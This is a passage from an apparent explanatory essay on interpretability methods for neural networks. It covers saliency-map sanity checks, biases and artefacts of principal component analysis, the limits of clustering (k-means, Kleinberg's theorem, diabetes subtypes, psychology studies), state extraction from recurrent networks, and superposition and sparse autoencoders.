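The ReLU switches off hidden units whose weight vectors point away from the input *x*, so every $w_i$ left in these sums has a positive component along *x*. In the gradient, the $v_i$ have both signs, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise. In the guided version, all the $v_i$ are positive, so the components along *x* add up while those perpendicular to *x* still cancel. With enough hidden units, the map looks like the input.

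Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove this for a family of methods that filter the backward pass, including Guided Backpropagation and a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a share of the output back through each layer. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Zheng, Sang and Xu rely on a layer-by-layer argument and experiments. Earlier tests fit the theory. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that don't modify the backward pass respond to randomised weights, at least when the result isn't multiplied by the input.

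Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which input information reaches the decision, rather than a score for each pixel. Under this interpretation, a random network lets the whole image through, so its map looks like the image. This helps explain the maps, but people still can't tell from the outline whether the network has learned the right thing.

### How later work revised the test

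The 2018 result depends partly on the images used. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their similar maps may both be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and a random network's map looked different from both.

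So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the model in some settings, contrary to what the 2018 paper suggested. But on ordinary photographs of one centred object, its map still fails to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but worry that the test is too weak to choose between methods, because the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass on the new tasks.

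In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against using the test to rank methods. They covered patches of each image with a blurred copy and checked how well each method's maps predicted the effect on the classifier's output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, although the gradient had done better on the randomisation test. This is partly because noisy maps do well on that test. Its usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between the maps from before and after randomisation, which is near zero for two maps of unrelated noise. Noisy methods, including the gradient, therefore seem highly sensitive to the model's weights.

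Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a flat patch of lake, no random layer above them can recover it, so a faithful map must leave the patch dark both before and after randomisation. The maps should therefore look somewhat similar. This explains the middle stages of the 2018 experiment well, but it doesn't explain why the guided maps still looked the same in the last stage, when no learned layer remained. The argument about positive terms explains that result.

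Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two changes to the test. One reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The other randomises all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. Researchers still use the original test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic while acknowledging the criticisms, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, recommends it for every method that works on images.

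The most defensible use of a parameter-sensitivity test is to reject a method for a particular task. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity to the model's parameters is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. For example, a program that fed the model's weights into a random-number generator and printed the noise would pass the test.

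Attributions for text have a problem similar to the edge problem. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two classifiers and argues that a preference for certain words or positions can come from the attribution method, the type of model or even the random seed. A high score for "the" may therefore be weak evidence that the classifier relies on that word. For models that write text, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that there can be no single standard, because the question an attribution answers depends on the set-up. On one model that routes its input through a few of many subnetworks, the attributions did not add up to the output, but their word rankings still passed tests based on deleting and inserting words.

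### Principal components

Inside a network there is no photograph to compare a map with, and a single layer may have thousands of activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to a few numbers per input:

1. Run the model on *n* inputs and put the activations in a table *X*, with one row per input and one column per activation.
2. Subtract each column's average.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any table of numbers into perpendicular directions and their sizes.
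4. Keep the few largest directions and drop the others.

In symbols, the decomposition and the share of variance that component *k* explains are

$$X = U S V^{\top}, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The columns of *V* are the principal components, the diagonal of *S* holds their sizes $s_k$, and *US* gives each input's position along every component. Some researchers apply SVD without subtracting the averages, and the first direction may then mainly reflect the average activation.

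Keeping the largest *r* components reconstructs *X* with the smallest squared error possible using *r* directions. This method chooses the components without using the model's output or the weights applied to the activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations, 10*z*₁ and *z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and each has a variance of 1. The next layer uses only the second activation, so the output is *z*₂. The activations have variances of 100 and 1, so the first principal component lies along the first activation and explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99 per cent. A researcher who keeps only this component has a nearly perfect copy of the activations but no information about the output. If the copy replaced the original activations, the model would give the same output for every input, and the copy's R-squared on the model's original output would be zero.

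Multiplying the second activation by 100 and dividing the weight applied to it by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But the variances are now 100 and 10,000, so *z*₂ explains 99 per cent of the variance and *z*₁ explains 1 per cent. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even though the largest principal component is *z*₁ in one and *z*₂ in the other. The same rescaling works in a ReLU layer for any positive multiplier, because ReLU(*cx*) = *c* ReLU(*x*) when *c* is positive.

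Rescaling every activation to a variance of 1 before applying PCA does not solve the problem. In the example, *z*₁ and *z*₂ would then count equally, even though the output ignores *z*₁. With thousands of activations, the method would give noise the same weight as signal.

### Why a feature that the model uses can be small

Training could make a component's size match its importance, even though the mathematics doesn't require it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks whose correct computation they knew. They gave a small network 32 binary inputs and trained it to report two features (again, properties of the input that the network represents) through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs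 was odd. The trained network reported both perfectly on unseen data, and each feature had the same role, determining one output.

In the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. A plot of the top two principal components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the values of the hard feature scattered through both. The hard feature was present in later components, which the plot left out, so anyone who had only the plot would conclude that the network did something very simple.

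The researchers then tested whether the network's answers depended on the small signal. For each feature, they took the difference between the typical activations with the feature present and with it absent, and added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about the hard feature for every test input without changing its answers about the easy one, and vice versa. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations. A low-variance feature may therefore be easier to disturb, even though the two features are equally important to the task.

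Several things make a feature large:

- Features that the network learns earlier take up more variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.
- A complicated feature can be built in several ways. XOR, for instance, is "either but not both", and also "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These routes leave different traces, so the variance spreads over more directions. Once the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap vanished.
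- Common features take up more variance than rare ones. The researchers compared features present in half of the examples with equally difficult ones present in a tenth, and the network learned all of them.

Some of the effect of frequency is arithmetic. If a feature is present in a fraction *p* of the inputs and moves the activations by a distance *d* when present, it adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². That is 0.25*d*² for a feature present half of the time and 0.09*d*² for one present a tenth of the time. The more common feature therefore adds almost three times as much variance, even if the network processes both in the same way. The rare feature may still be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

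No fixed correction will undo the bias, because its direction changes with the set-up. In some image networks, colour took up the most variance and was the easiest feature to learn. In ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry activations past each layer, shape took up more variance, although it was the hardest to learn. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, features that the model output earlier generally took up more variance. These were small networks on artificial tasks, but a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), points to similar findings in larger models with more natural data.

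The follow-up also shows that the bias distorts comparisons between models. Representational similarity analysis checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. By this measure, a network trained on both features was very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Neuroscientists use the same analysis to compare networks with brains, so a high score there may reflect a few simple features that almost any system would learn. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a whole field could end up studying the features that give the strongest signal, which they compare to searching under a streetlight.

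### Waves that the method makes

Sometimes the pattern in a component is not in the data at all. Suppose that someone records many random walks, each starting at zero and taking small independent steps up or down. No walk has a rhythm. If every walk is a row in the table and every moment a column, the components for long walks have a known form, with time *t* running from 0 to 1:

| Component | Shape over time | Share of variance (%) |
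|---|---|---|
| First | sin(π*t*/2), a quarter of a wave | 81.1 |
| Second | sin(3π*t*/2), three quarters of a wave | 9.0 |
| Third | sin(5π*t*/2), one and a quarter waves | 3.2 |

The waves appear because values at neighbouring moments are similar. The pattern with the greatest variance is therefore a broad one in which all the values move together. The next component must be perpendicular to it, so it has to change sign somewhere, and each later component has to change sign more often. PCA returns waves of rising frequency for much the same reason whenever nearby points in time or space have similar values.

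John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed in 2008 that this had probably affected some famous maps of human genetic variation. Geneticists had plotted the principal components of that variation across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens found similar patterns in simulated populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours, so the maps were compatible with ancient migrations but provided little evidence for them.

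In *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn made the corresponding argument for neuroscience, where recordings are nearly always smooth in time. He showed that PCA can also produce waves when the same pattern is shifted in time from one recording to the next. Ordinary cross-validation does not detect the problem, because a fresh set of random walks is as smooth as the old set and yields the same waves. A better control is to apply PCA to simulated data that are just as smooth but have no rhythm. The same control makes sense for a network's hidden states, since a smooth path through a text can produce arcs and loops on a plot of the top components.

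### Low-rank pictures that held up

A large component can still be a real part of the computation. In the experiments on small networks, the easy feature dominated the plot, and pushing the activations along its direction changed the networks' answers as expected.

In 2022 Ziming Liu and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. They plotted its internal codes for the numbers on their top two principal components and saw a ring form as the network began to generalise. A ring alone is weak evidence of how the network adds, because PCA readily produces waves. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) provided stronger evidence by working out from the weights and activations of a similar network that it turns each number into angles and adds by rotation. Removing the few frequencies in their account from the activations ruined the network's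 performance, while removing the others did not.

In another paper from 2008, Novembre and colleagues found that the top two components of Europeans' genetic data resemble a map of Europe, and that researchers can often use them to locate a person's origin to within a few hundred kilometres. The components were useful for this purpose even though similar ones had been poor evidence of how people's ancestors migrated.

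A picture can pass one test and still leave out something that matters. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that a two-dimensional plot clearly showed how deeply brackets were nested. But a low-rank copy that matched the network on familiar bracket structures matched it less well on new ones. Interventions can also miss things because, as Lampinen and colleagues note, researchers usually intervene on directions that PCA or a similar method has already picked out. A successful intervention confirms that such a direction matters, but the researchers may never have tested the directions that PCA dropped.

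## How clustering can be useful when there are no true clusters

Principal components keep each input's position along a few directions, while clustering keeps only the group that the input belongs to. Because a clustering method will divide even data that have no gaps, the groups may not be the natural kinds that people readily take them for. They can still be a good proxy, depending on what someone uses them for.

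### How k-means works

In k-means, one of the most common clustering methods, the user chooses the number of groups, *k*. The procedure is then:

1. Place *k* centres, for example on *k* randomly chosen points.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

The aim is to make the total squared distance between points and their centres as small as possible:

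$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - a_{\gamma(i)} \rVert^2$$

where γ(*i*) is the group of point *i* and $a_{\gamma(i)}$ is that group's centre. Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase this total, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the procedure always stops. But it may stop at a poor solution. Take the four corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high, and start with a centre in the middle of each long side. Every corner already has its nearest centre and nothing moves, although the total is 16. Separating the left corners from the right ones would give a total of 1. Users therefore run k-means from several starting positions and keep the best result.

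Now take points that lie evenly between 0 and 1, so that there are no groups to find. With *k* = 4, the best solution cuts the line into quarters with centres at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Evenly spread points have a variance of one twelfth of the squared width, so the whole line has a variance of 1/12 and each of *k* equal pieces has a variance of 1/(12*k*²). The share of variance that the centres explain is

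$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/(12k^2)}{1/12} = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

This is 75 per cent for two groups, 93.75 per cent for four and 99 per cent for ten. The 93.75 per cent could mislead a researcher into thinking that the points come in four kinds. The four groups separate 0.24 from 0.26 but put 0.01 and 0.24 together, and with *k* = 3 the boundaries move to 1/3 and 2/3, so none of the old ones remains. Repeating the analysis on a large new sample with *k* = 4 would give almost the same quarters, just as a fresh set of random walks yields the same waves, so replication is not evidence of real groups here.

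A fixed number of groups explains less of the variance when the data vary in more directions. If the data are spread evenly over a *d*-dimensional cube, dividing it into *k* equal smaller cubes explains 1 − 1/*k*<sup>2/*d*</sup> of the variance. With 16 groups, that is 99.6 per cent on a line, 93.75 per cent in a square and 75 per cent in four dimensions.

Clothing sizes show why such a division can be useful. Suppose that customers' chest measurements are spread evenly from 84 to 116 centimetres, and that a shirt maker cuts shirts for chests of 88, 96, 104 and 112 centimetres. Every customer is then within 4 centimetres of a size, and the maker needs only four patterns. The sizes work even though there is no natural boundary between medium and large customers. They would mislead only someone who used them for another purpose, such as a doctor who treated "large" as a medical condition.

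Real chest measurements bunch around the middle, so k-means places its centres closer together there and gives the largest and smallest customers the worst fit. A shirt maker who wants to limit the worst misfit should minimise the largest distance between any customer's measurement and the nearest centre, instead of the sum of squared distances.

### Why the right clusters depend on the aim

In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2015) argues that nobody can say which clusters are true until the researcher has said what the clusters are for. He distinguishes realist aims, where researchers want to discover a division that exists independently of them, from constructive aims, where they divide the data for practical reasons. The shirt maker's aim is constructive. A biologist who wants to separate species has a realist aim, but must still decide what counts as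 a species and how a difference between species would appear in the data.

Hennig lists 13 properties that someone might want from clusters. They include small differences within clusters, large differences between them, stability, roughly equal sizes and a match with some outside grouping. Different aims require different properties:

| Aim | What the clusters need |
|---|---|
| Showing one image for each group in a database | Members close to a typical example |
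| Dividing a market into segments that staff can use | Similar members, described by a few variables |
| Separating species | Separation between groups, with room for large differences within them |
| Describing social classes | Variables that fit the chosen idea of class, such as property, occupation or social contact |
| Compressing data before predicting something | Good predictions at the end |

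k-means suits the image database, because it directly minimises the distance to a typical example. It is a poor choice for species, which can vary a lot in size and geographical range. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, adds that k-means pays little attention to gaps and tolerates little spread within a cluster, even though real objects in an image may be widely spread.

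The properties can also conflict. When a ball of points sits inside a wide ring, splitting the data at the gap keeps the ring together, even though the largest distances in the data are between opposite sides of the ring. Someone who wants the members of a cluster to be similar has no reason to do this. Papers on clustering often use this example as proof that k-means fails, because it cuts through the ring instead of separating it from the ball, but this is a failure only if the clusters are meant to follow gaps.

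Even when we know exactly how data arose, there can be several legitimate ways to cluster them, each suited to a different question. Hennig constructs a distribution by mixing five bell-shaped components. It has four peaks and, at a suitable cut-off, three separate regions of high density. The best k-means division into five groups doesn't match the five components. Real data add a further problem, because a change in the distribution that is too small to detect without a huge sample can change the number of components needed to describe it.

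This doesn't make clustering arbitrary, because once researchers have stated an aim, they can learn from the data that a method serves it badly. Hennig describes clients who changed their specifications after seeing the resulting clusters. For a student data set, clusters based on science marks and clusters based on humanities marks are useful for different questions, and no one can tell which question to ask by using an automatic method for selecting variables.

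Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009), in *Clustering*, similarly argue that clusters should be judged by their end use. If a music service groups songs before recommending them, its engineers can treat the grouping as one more setting to tune. They need to know only whether the recommendations improve, even if the groups make no sense to a listener or change every month. In exploration, people look at the clusters to form hypotheses, and clusters that only fit noise waste their time. Guyon and colleagues point out that statistical significance therefore matters most for exploration, even though it seems the less exact use. They also reject general quality scores for comparing algorithms, because for any score that favours one algorithm, someone can invent a different score that favours its rival.

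### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave a mathematical reason for doubting that there is one ideal method. He considered any function that takes the distances between points and returns a division into groups, and proposed three properties that it should have:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups. Switching from miles to kilometres should make no difference.
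- **Consistency:** if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between the groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.
- **Richness:** every possible division of the points is the result for some set of distances.

No function has all three properties. To see why, suppose one does. By richness, it puts every point in its own group for some set of distances *d*₀, and puts all the points in a single group for another set *d*₁. We can multiply *d*₁ by a number large enough to make every distance at least as large as the corresponding one in *d*₀. By scale invariance, the function must still put all the points in a single group. But every distance in *d*₀ is between groups, and none of the scaled distances is smaller, so by consistency the function must also keep every point in its own group, which is a contradiction.

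Simple methods can satisfy any two of the three properties. Linking all points less than a kilometre apart violates only scale invariance. Setting the threshold to a fixed fraction of the largest distance restores scale invariance but violates consistency, because moving two groups apart can raise the threshold enough to merge other groups. Merging the closest groups until *k* remain violates richness, because the result always has *k* groups.

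Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that consistency requires too much. Suppose six tight groups sit at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, and someone moves them to 0, 1, 20, 21, 40 and 41. No distance between groups has shrunk, so a consistent method that found six groups before must still find six. Yet the groups now form three pairs, and three clusters look like the better answer. *Clustering Redemption* (2018) points out that shrinking distances within a group can cause the same problem, because the group may split into two.

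Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the axioms to measures that score a given division of the data. Consistency now requires only that the change not worsen the original division's score, so another division may improve more and end up with a better score. In this form the axioms are compatible. One measure that meets them, called relative margin, divides each point's distance from its nearest centre by its distance from the second nearest and averages the results. Lower values are better. The centres are actual data points, one from each group, chosen to give the lowest average.

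A ratio of this kind can distinguish between groupings that explain the same share of variance. Two groups explain 99 per cent of the variance of the points 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the relative margin is 0.10. Dividing evenly spread points into ten equal pieces also explains 99 per cent of their variance, but the average ratio is about 0.37 when each centre is in the middle of its piece.

The reply removes the contradiction but doesn't single out one correct way to cluster, so the user still has to choose between measures. A second measure that meets the axioms compares the longest step needed to walk through a group, from point to neighbouring point, with the shortest distance between groups. It favours keeping a ring of points together, while relative margin favours groups whose points are close to a centre.

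### When groups have separate causes

Some groups do exist before anyone looks for them. Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, give a simplified example from American politics. If being a Republican or a Democrat shapes people's opinions on vaccination and other COVID-19 measures, those opinions should form two clusters, and someone who had never heard of the parties could correctly infer that there were two groups. If people instead choose a party because of their separate opinions, the opinions may form a continuum.

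Groups with separate causes can still overlap too much to leave a visible gap, though. Toffalini and colleagues put the difference in average height between young men and women at nearly two standard deviations. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into a single peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so a chart of everyone's height may have only one peak. Combining measurements can help separate the groups. If they differ by 0.8 standard deviations on each of 16 unrelated measurements, the distance between their centres is 0.8 × √16, or 3.2 standard deviations.

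A correlation between measurements is weaker evidence. Two equal groups that differ by two standard deviations on each of two measurements produce an overall correlation of 0.5, even if the measurements are unrelated within each group. But a single population without any groups can have the same correlation. A more informative check is whether the correlation largely disappears within the proposed groups, as it should if group membership is its only source.

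The best evidence that clusters reflect a real division comes from outside the data used to find them. A genetic marker might separate the groups, or a treatment might work in one group and fail in another for reasons that the original measurements don't capture. In a neural network, researchers can intervene more directly. Lampinen and colleagues flipped a network's answer by moving activations from one cluster towards the other, which is much better evidence that the network uses the division than seeing the clusters on a plot.

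### Five subtypes of diabetes

In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues proposed dividing adult-onset diabetes into five subtypes. They clustered nearly 9,000 newly diagnosed Swedish patients using six variables: age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and antibodies that indicate an autoimmune attack on insulin-producing cells. They also found similar groups in other cohorts, and the groups had different risks of complications. Patients in the most insulin-resistant group were more likely to develop kidney disease, while eye damage was most common in a group with low insulin production. They hoped doctors could use the subtypes to identify high-risk patients early and choose treatments accordingly.

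In *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell (2024) thinks the researchers probably found only an inefficient way to sort patients by risk. The clustering assumes that patients within a group are alike, but Harrell says the researchers didn't check this for either the six variables or the patients' outcomes. He also cites a direct comparison by Dennis and colleagues in which models that predicted outcomes from patients' characteristics did better than the subtypes. He credits Darren Dahly with a simple example of the general problem, in which clustering shows only that people over 65 are older than people under 65.

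We would expect the subtypes to differ in risk and to reappear in other cohorts even if they were not separate diseases. If kidney risk rises smoothly with insulin resistance, any group with high resistance will have a high risk, and the same method will find such a group in every similar population. The autoimmune subtype has the strongest evidence of being a separate disease, because the antibodies point to a distinct cause. The other four might still be useful in a clinic, as shirt sizes are in a shop, but the test of that is whether doctors make better decisions with them than with the measurements themselves.

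Harrell proposes several tests of whether patient groups are useful. One is to predict outcomes from the group labels and each patient's distances from all the group centres. If the distances improve the predictions much, the labels leave out useful information. He would also require that the groups add predictive information beyond known risk factors, and that they remain stable when researchers resample the patients and let the number of groups vary. In a randomised trial, the groups should predict who benefits from a treatment better than the original variables do.

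He also suggests that more than 80 per cent of patients should lie closer to their own cluster's centre than a fifth of the median distance between centres. If we cut evenly spread points into four clusters, only 60 per cent are that close, so the clusters fail. But if we cut the same points into ten, every point passes. The test can therefore show that labels are precise enough to replace the measurements, but not that the groups are separate.

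### Telling one cluster from two

Psychologists use clustering to look for hidden types of people. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 191 studies from 2016 to 2020 that clustered people by cognitive or behavioural measurements, and none found only one cluster. The median study had 322 participants and found three clusters. Only 86 studies explicitly reported testing whether there was just one cluster, and 65 started their search at two clusters. In 92 studies, the clusters differed mainly in whether scores were low or high on almost everything.

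Such a pattern can come from a single population. Scores on cognitive tests tend to rise and fall together, so the cloud of points is longer in one direction. Splitting the cloud along its length produces groups of low, middle and high scorers, much as k-means splits the evenly filled line. In one simulation, Toffalini and colleagues drew 200 people from a single population and gave each person eight measurements, with a correlation of 0.3 between every two measurements. A method that fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters found between two and four clusters in all 1,000 runs.

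They then tested this method and two others in a wider range of conditions, with 500 simulated data sets for each. When there was one population, all three methods usually gave the right answer if the measurements were almost unrelated. The methods did clearly worse when correlations were around 0.2, particularly with many measurements and many participants, so collecting more data doesn't reliably help. The mixture method's accuracy recovered when correlations were around 0.5 and there were at least 250 participants, presumably because a single elongated cluster then fitted the data clearly better than several round ones.

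When there were two true groups, the results depended on how far apart they were. At a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations on each measurement, which the researchers consider plausible for cognitive psychology, two of the methods often reported two clusters but assigned people to them no better than chance. A study may therefore report the correct number of clusters without having found the actual groups. At about 1.5 standard deviations, most methods worked well in most conditions.

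These simulations used bell-shaped data and at most two groups, so the error rates won't carry over directly to other fields. They suggest a more general remedy, which is testing whether a single cluster fits the data and running the same method on simulated data with the same correlations but no groups.

### Clusters inside recurrent networks

Clusters in a neural network may be useful if they preserve the steps of a computation. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a set of activations, called its hidden state, after each symbol. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to replace such networks with finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of states according to a table of rules. They run the network on many sequences, record its hidden states and divide these into clusters. Each cluster becomes one state of the machine. They then fill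 in the table by recording which cluster comes next for each cluster and symbol.

Here is an artificial example in which the hidden state is a single number *x* and each input *b* is 0 or 1:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x + b}{2}$$

After a long run of coin-toss inputs, the hidden states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they form no groups. But an input of 1 always moves *x* into the upper half, and an input of 0 always moves it into the lower half. We can therefore tell the latest input from which half *x* is in, and the latest two from which quarter. Using the quarters as four clusters gives a machine that remembers the latest two inputs exactly, even though there are no gaps between the clusters.

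| Number of clusters | Variance explained (%) | Correct about the latest input (%) | Correct about the latest two inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 96 | 90 | 80 |

The last two columns give the accuracy of the best guess from the cluster alone. Going from four clusters to five improves the copy of the hidden states but makes the machine worse at this task. There is also no true number of states, because *x* keeps a trace of every past input and more clusters can recover more of those inputs. John Kolen objected similarly in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that the extracted machine depends on how the researcher divides up the hidden states.

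The extracted machine can still be useful. In 1992 Lee Giles and colleagues trained recurrent networks to recognise strings that followed simple grammars, then extracted machines from the networks by dividing their hidden states into regions. Some machines classified unseen strings better than the networks they came from. These machines are better descriptions of the grammar, but they classify some of those strings differently from the networks.

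### Clusters compared with sparse autoencoders

Researchers also cluster the activations of language models. Friedman and colleagues used clusters to simplify attention, the operation that moves information between words in a transformer. A common argument for sparse autoencoders is that they often explain over 90 per cent of the variance in a model's activations, which might suggest that the activations consist of a few active features at a time. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, examined this argument by testing whether k-means, which gives each activation vector a single label, could explain nearly as much.

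He used Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 activations at each point he examined, and fitted the clusters to activations from a million tokens (words or pieces of words). His corrected figures for the variance explained are:

| Layer | 4,096 clusters (%) | 16,384 clusters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 75.1 |

These figures are similar to those of basic sparse autoencoders and lower than those of better ones. When Heimersheim kept the top 100 principal components and used about 4,000 clusters for the rest, the figures rose to 94.1 per cent for layer 3 and 86.0 per cent for layer 4.

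He had to correct his first comparison mainly because it mixed two definitions of explained variance. The usual one is R-squared over all the activation vectors together. The other divides each vector's squared error by its squared distance from the average and then averages these ratios, which gives more weight to vectors near the average. Suppose two vectors have squared distances of 1 and 99 from the average and squared errors of 1 and 9. The usual definition gives 90 per cent explained, and the other gives about 45 per cent.

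Heimersheim regards the corrected result as evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. It does weaken the argument from explained variance, since a very different kind of proxy also scores highly, but it doesn't show that the activations fall into clusters. He skimmed examples from the clusters and found that those in the same cluster tended to share a context or a word. One would expect the same if a continuous cloud were cut into thousands of small regions.

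Heimersheim tentatively reported that clustering explained 70 to 85 per cent of the variance in random data, but warned readers not to trust the unchecked code. The figure depends heavily on how the random data is generated. If it comes from a bell-shaped distribution with equal variance in all 512 directions, information theory shows that 16,384 centres can explain at most about 4 per cent of the variance. A score of 70 per cent or more would therefore require data with much more structure, such as variance concentrated in a few directions. Real activations could score highly for the same reason, without forming any groups. The useful control is random data with the same variances and correlations as the activations.

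k-means and sparse autoencoders are also closely related mathematically. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that a sparse autoencoder generalises k-means. k-means rebuilds each point from one centre at a fixed strength, whereas a sparse autoencoder can combine several directions and vary the strength of each. They also prove that a third method can be more accurate than a sparse autoencoder: divide the data into regions, then apply PCA separately within each one. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters, the sparse autoencoder's error fell between those of k-means and this combined method.

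The combined method is accurate but harder to interpret, because its components have a different meaning in every region. A sparse autoencoder uses the same set of directions everywhere, so a researcher can try to give each one a single interpretation. Sharing directions also reduces the number of units needed to describe combinations of properties. If a text can have or lack each of 20 properties independently, describing every combination with one label per text takes 2<sup>20</sup> clusters, or over a million, whereas 20 features that can be active together are enough.

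## Describing a network's activations with a few features at a time

To describe activations as combinations of features, researchers first have to find the features. Many of a network's individual neurons are hard to interpret as single features because each responds to several unrelated things.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

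Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for one feature. A value of −0.5 on the first could come from French or from code. But we can recover the features by scoring each one, which means multiplying the two activations by the two numbers in its row and adding the results. For a legal text, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

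This works less well when several features are present at once. For code with French comments, the activations are −1 and 0, so French and code each score 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are equally strong, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. Superposition is therefore practical only if few features are active at a time. That is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most sentences.

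### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Barez and colleagues trace the method back to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into the strengths *z* of a much larger set of units, called latents. The decoder then rebuilds *x* from those strengths:

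$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For each latent, the encoder determines when it is active, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over activations from a large amount of text:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

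The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the latents. The standard recipe also fixes every decoder column at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the strengths and double the columns' lengths, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders of typical sizes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. These expanded 2,304 activations into 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active on an average token.

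The penalty assumes that a few features, each with a fixed direction and a strength of zero or more, account for each activation vector. It favours the description with the smallest total strength, whether or not the network uses that description. It also makes even correct latents too weak. If a feature's true strength is *a* and its latent has strength *z*, the loss for that latent is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. A feature weaker than λ/2 is therefore given a strength of zero. TopK, a popular variant, avoids this shrinkage by keeping only the *k* strongest latents, but it assumes that every token needs the same number.

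### How a general feature goes missing

A preference for short descriptions can also change what a latent means. Suppose a network represents "animal" with a direction *u* and "dog" with a perpendicular direction *v*, both of length 1. A text about a cat gives the activation vector *u*. Since every dog is an animal, a text about a dog gives *u* + *v*. An autoencoder could learn the two true directions, or it could learn *u* and a combined direction, (*u* + *v*)/√2:

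| Text | True directions | Penalty | With a combined dog latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | animal = 1 | λ | animal = 1 | λ |
| Dog | animal = 1, dog = 1 | 2λ | combined dog = √2 | 1.41λ |

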